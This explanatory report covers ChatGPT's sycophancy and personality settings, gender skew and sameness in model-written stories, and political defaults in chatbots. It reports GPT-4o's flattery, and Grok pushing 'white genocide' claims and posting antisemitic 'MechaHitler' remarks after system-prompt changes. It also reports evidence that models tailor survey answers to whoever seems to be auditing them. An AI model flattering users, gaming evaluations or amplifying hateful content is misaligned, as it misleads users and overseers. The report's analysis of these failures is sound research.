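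These subscribers were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier. But The Decoder describes GPT-4o in general as known for a complacent, people-pleasing style, and reports that some users had grown attached to it. This complicates OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. People can be satisfied with a chatbot for months without getting better advice from it, so measuring approval over a longer period won't necessarily detect flattery.

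In November 2025, OpenAI added Professional, Candid and Quirky styles to the menu with GPT-5.1. By December, users could choose among seven base styles, which TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* lists as Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. On 19 December, OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headings and lists, and emoji. Users can set each to more, less or default, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

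On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, arguing that the new controls were in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms the date and adds that the model stayed available to developers through the API.

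The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored the model for paying subscribers, so free users may have had no chance to choose it, and subscribers had to select it in place of the default. The figure could also represent a large number of people. OpenAI doesn't give the total it used, but 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users it reported in April 2025 would be half a million.

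A preset also can't preserve a particular model's manner. Developers can produce similar personalities by writing instructions, according to OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality*, but how a model follows those instructions depends on its training. The Friendly option may keep its name while its answers change with every new model. OpenAI said the GPT-4o protest had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after launch.

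OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes the current settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, which cover the same traits as the December 2025 controls. They work alongside the chosen personality, custom instructions and saved memories, and apply to both the current chat and new ones. The warmth menu is initially set to Default, so users who never open it get the manner OpenAI chose.

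OpenAI was still correcting that choice in late 2026. On 29 October, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give shorter answers with less "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's notices. The change applied to signed-out users and those on the Free and Go plans. Subscribers on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans got it only in the model used after they reached their message limit, so for a time GPT-6's default manner depended on what the user paid. The notice includes no reason for the difference and no information about how flattering either version was.

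### What the Model Spec lets users override

OpenAI's Model Spec sorts its fixed rules and defaults into five levels of authority. The fixed rules are at the root level or the system level, where only OpenAI can change them, for instance to protect younger users. The defaults are at the developer, user and guideline levels. Only an explicit instruction can override a default at the developer or user level, but context is enough to override a guideline. For example, a user who asks ChatGPT to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

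In the October 2025 version, "Don't be sycophantic" is a user-level default. OpenAI (2025) explains that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that feedback on someone's work should be constructive. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't have the traditional 5-7-5 syllables. An acceptable answer praises the poem's details and also mentions the form, but praise alone breaks the rule. In another, a user thinks that a correct definition of the US electoral college is "kind of bad". The assistant should neither call the definition perfect nor invent faults to agree with the user.

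Since this is a user-level default, someone can explicitly ask for uncritical praise and get it, but merely sounding hopeful shouldn't be enough. The Spec also states that customisation and personalisation in OpenAI's own consumer products should never override anything above the guideline level. A Friendly preset may therefore make an answer warmer, but it shouldn't stop the model from mentioning the missing syllables.

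The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Users can still explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are still weak defaults. The section containing the limit on customisation is also unchanged.

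OpenAI did change some individual defaults. It moved the model's duty to control the side effects of its actions from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly set it aside. It also retired most of its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that this removed or played down principles such as kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which he doesn't regard as matters of style. If ChatGPT is trained with less written guidance on warmth, its manner may depend more on whatever its reward signals favour.

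The new text also addresses the mistake of April 2025 more directly. It warns equally against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but the decision remains theirs. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how the model should use context and memories to understand what people want. This matters for sycophancy because a model that remembers a user's opinions has more of them to agree with.

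OpenAI has also used public input to revise the Spec, as it promised after the April update. Its revision of 12 September 2025 included changes based on a public consultation called Collective Alignment. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI also mentions feedback forms and published criticism. Anyone who works at the company can propose changes, but a group of staff from different departments approves the final text, so the public can only advise on the defaults. The release notes don't identify the participants in the consultation or the suggestions that OpenAI rejected.

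The campaign for GPT-4o was another kind of public input, with a quicker and more visible effect. It came from people who cared enough to protest, many of them paying customers. People who had found GPT-4o too flattering had less reason to campaign once it was gone. A survey of a representative sample would include both groups in proportion to their size, though OpenAI would still have to decide whose wishes should shape the default.

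### How sycophantic are newer models?

OpenAI has published scores for how well its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. Its tests use a few examples for each part of the document, including the parts on personality and tone. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant 84%. Among the Thinking models, which reason before they answer, GPT-5 scored 89% and GPT-5.4 scored 87%.

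Failures fell from 28% for GPT-4o to between 11% and 18% for the later models. Part of this improvement is an artefact of judging older models by newer policies, though OpenAI considers that effect small. Most of the gain came with GPT-5, with no clear trend afterwards. The figures end with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, so they don't cover GPT-6.

These scores don't isolate sycophancy, so a model could improve on dozens of other rules and still flatter people as much as before. The October 2026 update to GPT-6 is indirect evidence that some excess flattery remained, at least in the version for free users, but it doesn't show how common it was.

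The Spec's definition allows a more direct measurement. A tester could ask 100 factual questions in neutral wording, then ask them again with the user stating a wrong answer. If the model got 90 right the first time and 75 the second, the 15-point drop would measure its tendency to give in, separately from what it doesn't know. For feedback on writing, the tester could submit the same poems twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the criticism. These tests would miss some of what went wrong in April 2025, such as encouraging someone's anger, which takes longer conversations and human judges to detect.

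### Can users choose a harmful default?

The menu of personalities may let people choose the same flattery that OpenAI withdrew as harmful. The people who most want constant agreement may be the ones it harms most, such as someone in a manic episode who is planning to spend all their savings. That person might set warmth and enthusiasm to "More" and get replies that encourage the plan. OpenAI could then argue that the user had chosen this behaviour.

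OpenAI's answer is that the settings affect only ChatGPT's tone and style, not what it can do, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*. The Spec's limit on customisation supports this separation. In October 2025, OpenAI also extended its guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania, so that the model should acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. It added a root-level section, which no choice of personality should override, telling the model to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance, even when someone treats it as a companion.

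Removing the menu also wouldn't stop users from asking for praise, since they could already do so in custom instructions. The April update changed ChatGPT's manner for people who had chosen nothing and didn't know that anything had changed, whereas someone who selects Friendly at least knows about the choice and can undo it.

These replies are good reasons to offer users a choice of settings, but they don't establish that every setting is safe. Style and substance are hard to separate in practice. In the haiku example, the warmest answer also leaves out the criticism. Whether ChatGPT keeps the criticism when warmth is set to More has to be tested rather than inferred from a statement about what the settings are meant to do.

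Seven base styles and four controls with three positions each give 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations to test, before adding custom instructions and memories. OpenAI could run the paired questions on only the default and the settings most likely to make the model give in to mistaken users, such as Friendly with warmth and enthusiasm at More. If the model did so no more often there than at the default, the claim that the settings change only the tone would have much better support. The default should still get the most scrutiny, since it also reaches people who never open the menu.

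## Stories by language models: sameness and missing female characters

When a user asks for a story without specifying the characters, a language model uses its defaults. In a study that the University of Washington publicised in August 2026, only 2.2% of the models' stories about talking animals had a female main character. Language models also tend to write much the same story each time, and making their stories more varied doesn't necessarily add female characters.

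### 23,800 talking animals

In *Neutrality Bites*, a June conference paper, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six language models the start of a story, in which an animal says "I must go to the river" and arrives there. The models had to continue the story in up to three sentences. The researchers used seven animals, four places and up to three temperatures (settings for how random the text is), and ran each combination 50 times, producing 23,800 stories. UW News summarises the paper in *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026).

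The researchers used software to code each animal's sex by its pronouns. The software identified which pronouns referred to the animal, then labelled the animal male ("he"), female ("she"), neutral ("it" or "they") or without a pronoun ("the bear"). It had an average F1 score of 0.95 on 200 stories that the researchers labelled by hand.

The table adds two comparisons from The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), a data-journalism project that Walsh also worked on. One is a survey in which about 1,300 people completed nearly the same line without knowing the survey was about gender. The other is a count of more than 800 animal characters in about 300 popular children's books. The last column leaves out neutral characters.

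| Source | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of "he" and "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
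| People in the survey | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| Published books | 2.6% | 66.1% | 31.3% | 32% |

The press release's rounded figures of 57%, 41% and 2% therefore match the paper. Results varied a lot by animal. Birds were neutral in 96.3% of the stories about them, and dogs were male in 66.6%. Eight of the 3,400 stories about bears had a female bear. More than half of all the female characters were cats.

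Neither comparison is exact. The survey used only the river, and in the models' river stories 65.6% of the animals were neutral, 31.6% male and 2.8% female. Finkley and colleagues report that models were six times less likely than people to create a female character, but for river stories alone they were about five times less likely. The respondents were readers of The Pudding and people who saw the survey on social media, so they don't represent the public. Books are much longer than three sentences, and The Pudding notes that neutral wording is easier to maintain in a short text. The prompt didn't mention children, although the press release describes the results as kids' stories. OpenAI had retired both of its models in the study from ChatGPT before the June conference.

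### Did neutral wording remove the female characters?

Finkley and colleagues speculate that developers use neutral wording as a guardrail against gender bias, and argue that this wording ends up erasing female characters. In UW News, Walsh calls the guardrail explanation "our hypothesis" and points out that researchers can only test most of these models from the outside. GeekWire nevertheless reported the explanation as a finding of the study.

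The study's figures suggest that neutral wording is at most part of the explanation. If it had replaced male and female characters at the same rate, the ratio of male to female characters would have stayed near the survey's three to one, but in the models' stories it was 19 to one. Olmo 3 used neutral wording most and had the highest female share among its gendered characters. GPT-5.1 and Gemini used it least, and only 3% of their gendered characters were female. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, the neutral share fell by 24 percentage points, the male share rose by 25 and the female share fell by one. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, and Mistral's model used very neutral wording but had almost no female characters. Still, simply telling a model to use less neutral wording could well produce more male bears.

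GPT-5.1 also does not seem to follow a general rule against guessing an animal's sex. It was gender-neutral in 99.3% of stories about birds, but made dogs, bears, pigs, rabbits and mice male more than 77% of the time.

Readers may also assume that gender-neutral characters are male. Publishers Weekly describes a 1987 study in which mothers reading aloud to their children called gender-neutral animals male 95% of the time. If readers still do this, most of the gender-neutral animals in the models' stories will come across as male.

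Researchers could look for the cause by running the same prompts on a model at each stage of its training. Olmo 3 suits this because its developers publish the base model (the version before post-training), the later checkpoints and the data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) already uses these checkpoints to test stories about people in different occupations. If the share of ungendered animals jumped at one stage, researchers could look for such animals in that stage's data, retrain without those examples and see whether the jump disappeared. That would establish the cause for Olmo 3 only. Outsiders would need to see the instructions OpenAI and Google gave their raters and trainers to know whether either company wanted ungendered animals.

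A comparison with human characters would also help, since a guardrail against gender bias should affect them at least as much. The 2.2% figure doesn't apply to stories in general. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that 61% of the gender cues in the short stories it tested were male and 39% were female.

### Why post-training makes stories alike

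For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models using five prompts. Just 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of them.

One explanation is that raters like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and write the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* as

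*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + *α* log *π*_ref(*y* | *x*) + *ε*(*x*)

Here *r*_true is the answer's real quality, *π*_ref is the probability that the base model gives that answer (a measure of how typical it is), *α* is the strength of the bias, and *ε* is noise. To estimate *α*, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and checked whether the more typical one was rated more helpful. It tended to be, with an *α* of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. But a clearly written answer may be both more helpful and more predictable than an equally correct one, so some of this measured bias could be good judgement by the raters.

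With a penalty *β* for moving away from the starting model, as in the GPT-4o example, the best result multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/*β*). The typicality term then becomes a power of the original probability:

*π**(*y* | *x*) ∝ *π*_ref(*y* | *x*)^*γ* × e^(*r*_true/*β*), where *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

If several answers are equally good, they differ only in the first factor. Any positive *α* makes *γ* greater than 1, which increases the share of the most typical answer.

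Suppose a model can write three equally good stories about a bear, with the probabilities in the first row of the table. If *α* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.2, then *γ* is 4. Raising 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the fourth power gives 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016, and dividing each by their sum gives the last row.

| Model | Looks for honey | Opens a bakery | Learns to sail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (*γ* = 1) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
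| *β* = 0.4 (*γ* = 2.5) | 72% | 20% | 7% |
| *β* = 0.2 (*γ* = 4) | 87% | 11% | 2% |

The raters in this example only mildly preferred the familiar, but someone who asks the last model for ten stories has a 24% chance of getting honey in all ten, up from 0.1% before training.

The same arithmetic could remove most female characters without any rule about gender. If the survey's shares stand in for the base model, a *γ* of 2.5 turns 47% neutral, 40% male and 13% female into 58%, 39% and 3%, which is very close to the average for the six models. This is only a rough illustration, because the individual models are far from that average and the survey isn't a base model. The calculation also fails for bears, which people made male slightly more often than neutral. Sharpening should therefore have favoured male bears, but 54.5% of the bears in the models' river stories were neutral. Something else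 may also push the models toward neutral wording.

Typicality bias in ratings can't be the whole cause of sameness either. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems by Tulu 3, an open model, at each stage of its training. Variety fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, and to 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss came before preference training.

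The example answers used in fine-tuning seem to matter a lot. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3 across 15 tasks. The version fine-tuned on answers from just two other models lost 62% of its variety in meaning at that stage. The version fine-tuned on answers from broader sources was down by 38%, even though its fine-tuning started from the first version. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) instead attribute the loss of variety to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which they say gives majority opinions too much weight.

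The lighthouse stories are hard to reconcile with the typicality account. Hamilton and Mimno found that the 11 words are uncommon in published literature and in pretraining data, but appear in preference data that current models have probably all used. The formula exaggerates what the base model already favours, so it doesn't easily explain a name that was rare to begin with. A small dataset may have had a disproportionate effect. The problem also appears in Zhang and colleagues' own paper, where three stories that had to start with "Without a goodbye" all continue with the disappearance of a woman called Elara.

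### Asking for five answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling tries to recover the lost variety with a prompt alone. The user or the product asks the model for five stories about a bear instead of one, each with its probability, and then picks one at random or according to those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model asked for a joke will most typically give the most typical joke, but if asked for a distribution, it will most typically give a spread of jokes similar to the spread in its pretraining data. A prompt can also ask only for answers with a probability below, say, 10%, which increases variety further.

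In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from an ordinary prompt. After Tulu's preference training, the method kept about 67% of the base model's variety, while ordinary prompts kept 24%. People also rated how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer | List of answers | Answers with probabilities |
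|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list gave almost all of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also casts doubt on the need for probabilities. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the right answers when asked for a plain list of up to 100, but 87.2% when it had to add probabilities. Llama 8B, a small open model, did slightly better with probabilities.

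Zhang and colleagues describe the poems as comparable in quality, but acknowledge that the basic method lowers quality somewhat, more so in smaller models. In larger models, versions of the method that have the model reason step by step first, or that ask for more answers over several turns, avoided the drop and improved the writing. The user also has to wait and pay for five stories to get one.

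The paper's ready-made prompt asks for a short story about a bear, but the tests measured differences in meaning, not how often the bear was female. A method that restores the distribution in the pretraining data also restores its skew. If that distribution resembled The Pudding's children's books, female characters would become much more common, but male characters would still outnumber them two to one.

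### How alike are different models?

Switching to another model may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times. They compared the answers using cosine similarity, the measure that Urman and colleagues used for revised prompts. The average similarity within a single model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, and averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth, starting with "Empower Your Journey".

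These numbers are less dramatic than they seem, because answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20–32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with randomly paired answers, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, though they describe this as a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline.

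Some excess similarity remains. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 for similarity two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. In a new test of 15 more recent models, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river. People have made this comparison since Heraclitus, so judging the models fairly requires human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from paid participants online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

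Rewording the prompt to tell the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled one measure of variety, from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance.

### Varied wording, varied stories and a fair cast

Olmo 3's stories show a similar split between wording and content. Karouzos and colleagues found that variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. But an AI judge rated the finished model's stories above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so going back to the base model would be a poor solution.

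Several training methods from 2026 aim to keep both quality and variety. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) teaches a model when to draw on its base version's variety and when to rely on its post-training. Human judges rated the resulting model's output more creative than that of ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the target text, and that fine-tuning can correct both too much and too little variety.

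Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, train language models on novels and short stories, then use reinforcement learning to reward groups of stories that differ in genre, style, tone and names. A story gets the variety reward only if it meets a minimum standard of quality. Their method raised measures of variety by more than 9% on average over the alternatives while maintaining overall quality. The reward for names depends on how many stories in the group use the same one. In a group of ten, "Elias" scores 0 if it appears in every story, while a name that appears in only one scores 1. This should make names repeat less often, but ten different male names would still each score 1.

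Conversely, stories can have a balanced cast and still hardly vary. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) presents a method for diffusion language models, which start with a masked text and fill in the words in a flexible order. The method first picks the main character's sex, with equal odds, and the model then writes the rest of the story around it. Even for the occupations with the strongest stereotypes, the share of women stayed within 5 percentage points of half for one model and 7 for the other. But when the models always chose the most likely next word, each prompt produced just two stories, one about a man and one about a woman.

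A developer who wants both more varied stories and more female characters has to set a target for the characters as well as a reward for variety. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, describe a method that could be adapted for this. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear across a model's answers, an AI judge labels the answers, and training improves their quality while keeping the mix near the target. In theory, this changes how common each perspective is without changing the best mix of answers within it. They tested the method on cultural values, not characters, but a developer could replace the perspectives with "female", "male" and "neutral".

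They also found that training a model toward one side of a disagreement over values gradually weakened its ability to express the other side on request, mostly because it stopped recognising which answer fitted. If the same is true of characters, a model that learns to write only male bears by default may eventually get worse at writing female ones, even when users ask for them.

A target gender ratio is easier to choose for talking animals than for doctors or popes. Real-world statistics hardly apply to a bear that goes shopping, and no historical fact requires the bear to be male unless the prompt refers to an existing character. Using equal numbers of male and female characters therefore doesn't make the stories less accurate. The developer still has to decide how many characters should stay gender-neutral.

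Counting pronouns also doesn't measure what the characters do. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) studies stories written for a particular child, and proposes that changing the child's gender shouldn't restrict the abilities, activities or roles in the story when nobody has mentioned the child's interests. Published books often restrict female characters in a similar way. According to Publishers Weekly, many of the female animals in Walsh's sample were mothers in the background of a male character's story. A model could make half of its bears female and still give them only background roles like these.

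## Political defaults: Grok's system prompt and the US federal order

Language models also have political defaults. If a user asks about gun control without asking for a particular view, these defaults determine which arguments come first, what each side is called and whether the answer includes an opinion. In May and July 2025, a few lines in a system prompt changed these defaults in Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Later in July, the US government set political conditions for the language models it buys.

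### An unauthorised change in May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody edited the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. IT-Online reported that Grok then repeatedly raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa without citing research or sources. xAI said two days later that the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke the company's policies. According to Neowin, the person who made the edit got around xAI's code review, and xAI didn't name them.

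xAI didn't publish the wording either. Grok told users that it had orders to accept the claim as real and to bring it up even in unrelated answers. That would explain what it did, but such self-descriptions are unreliable.

xAI had blamed an unauthorised change once before, in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. After the second incident it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could comment on every edit. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists two more measures: extra checks to stop employees editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

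### The lines xAI blamed in July

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published system prompt. The instruction was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction that day.

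On 12 July xAI blamed a set of old instructions rather than the new line, which had looked like the obvious cause. It said that an update to the code that feeds the bot had brought the old instructions back. The update was live for 16 hours, from about 11 p.m. on 7 July to about 3 p.m. on 8 July, the day of the posts. xAI identified the lines it blamed partly through ablations, which remove one part of a system to see what changes. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third was an instruction to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

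xAI's account fits the timing better than the weekend edit alone does, but the weekend line was also active, and xAI hasn't published the results of its experiments. xAI also said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Musk was less sure, writing in a post reproduced by Maginative that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, but "too much garbage" was coming in from the foundation model. Both could be right, since the old lines may have triggered the posts and the model's training may have determined their content.

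### Why a short instruction spreads

Two of the three lines don't mention politics, but they could still change political answers because a system prompt's effects aren't automatically limited to the topics it mentions. The model processes the prompt before every message, and each word it generates depends on all the text so far, including text unrelated to the question.

The model also has to infer what kind of speaker it should sound like. People who announce that they enjoy offending the politically correct tend to differ from other writers in their jokes, insults and favourite subjects too, and a model trained on their writing can pick up the whole bundle from one sentence. A simplified way to write this is

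P(*y* | *s*, *x*) = Σ P(*v* | *s*, *x*) P(*y* | *v*, *x*)

where *s* is the system prompt, *x* is the user's post, *y* is the reply, and the sum runs over possible voices *v*. Changing *s* shifts the mix of voices, and so the replies to every *x*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Grok has a 0.5% chance of answering an ordinary post in a hostile voice. Adding an instruction that is 20 times as likely to go with that voice as with any other raises the chance to about 9%. An extremist post that is ten times as likely to go with the hostile voice would, without the instruction, raise it to about 5%. With both, the chance is about 50%. The example shows how an instruction that seems tolerable in tests with polite posts could fail badly in an extremist thread. This matches xAI's explanation that the old code made Grok susceptible to the views in users' posts.

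Changing the prompt can also make answers more balanced. Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that a small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral and more trusted.

A developer can quickly reverse a change to a system prompt because it doesn't alter the model's weights. Deleting a line takes effect on the next request. OpenAI's first remedy for GPT-4o's flattery relied on how quickly a prompt can be changed. However, deleting a line only restores the model's previous behaviour, and if Musk was right about Grok's training, xAI wasn't satisfied with that behaviour either.

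### Anthropic's paired prompts

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, released an automated test of political even-handedness. Fortune (2025) linked the release to the US administration's campaign against "woke AI". Each item is a pair of requests on the same contested topic from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, jokes and requests for the model's opinion.

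Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. For even-handedness, it checked whether both answers in a pair had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

| Model | Tested with a system prompt? | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
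| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

The test also measured how often answers acknowledged the opposing view. Among the four models that did so most, the rate ranged from 31% for Llama 4 to 46% for Opus 4.1. Refusals were rare, and Llama 4 had the highest rate at 9%.

Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, an obvious weakness, so it repeated part of the grading with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But the top four models are within three points of each other, so an 8% disagreement between graders is enough to make their order unreliable. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports the largest gap between graders for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but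 didn't do what the user asked.

The comparison between companies is also uneven. Anthropic had recently added instructions to Claude's published system prompt telling it to behave in ways that score well on the test. GPT-5 was tested without a system prompt, so its 89% isn't a score for ChatGPT.

Anthropic acknowledges that the test mostly covers US politics and only single exchanges. The second limit matters when interpreting Grok 4's 96%, because the July posts came from an earlier configuration of Grok replying inside threads on X, and a test made of isolated requests wouldn't recreate those conditions. Many of the requests also name a side, so they measure whether a model serves both sides equally well when asked, rather than what it says when nobody has asked for a side.

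### OpenAI's five slants

The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month earlier, comes closer to measuring a default. It has about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: charged liberal, neutral liberal, neutral, neutral conservative and charged conservative. For the US border with Mexico, the neutral question is what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version begins with the claim that the country is being invaded.

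GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even OpenAI's own reference answers scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias, while charged questions produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal ones had the strongest effect. That asymmetry could come from the models or from the questions, since the two charged versions may not be equally provocative.

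OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, and OpenAI doesn't give the share that do. If one response in 100 were political, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of the political responses.

OpenAI's test covers US English text and leaves out web search. OpenAI built it to train its models as well as to test them, so a falling score is weaker evidence of reduced political bias, as with the thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o. Outsiders can rerun Anthropic's test because the company released its dataset and grading prompts, whereas OpenAI's post gives only examples and a simplified version of the grader's instructions.

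### Does a model have one political leaning?

Other tests ask models survey questions and compare their answers with the public's. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) sums up this research differently from the two companies, reporting that studies have consistently found most leading models to be left of centre. The evidence on Grok is mixed. Some evaluations also place it left of centre, but another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. These findings are compatible with a high score for even-handedness, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still lean to one side when it answers survey questions.

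A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave survey questions to six models in April 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured how far their answers were from those of Democrats and Republicans. It argues that such audits pick up a model's tendency to give answers that suit whoever appears to be running the test. If so, a single score for a model's politics partly reflects how the test was presented.

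Newer models may differ from those tested in 2025. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that they performed similarly to earlier models on prompts about "bias and integrity". That category is much broader than politics, so the results don't show whether the 94% and 95% scores still hold.

### The order of July 2025

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025, two weeks after the MechaHitler posts. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological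 dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

The order's first example is Gemini's 2024 pictures, though the order doesn't name Google. It says a major model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because its developer had trained it to put DEI ahead of accuracy. Google had blamed faulty tuning, and the most likely mechanism was words added to the prompt, not training.

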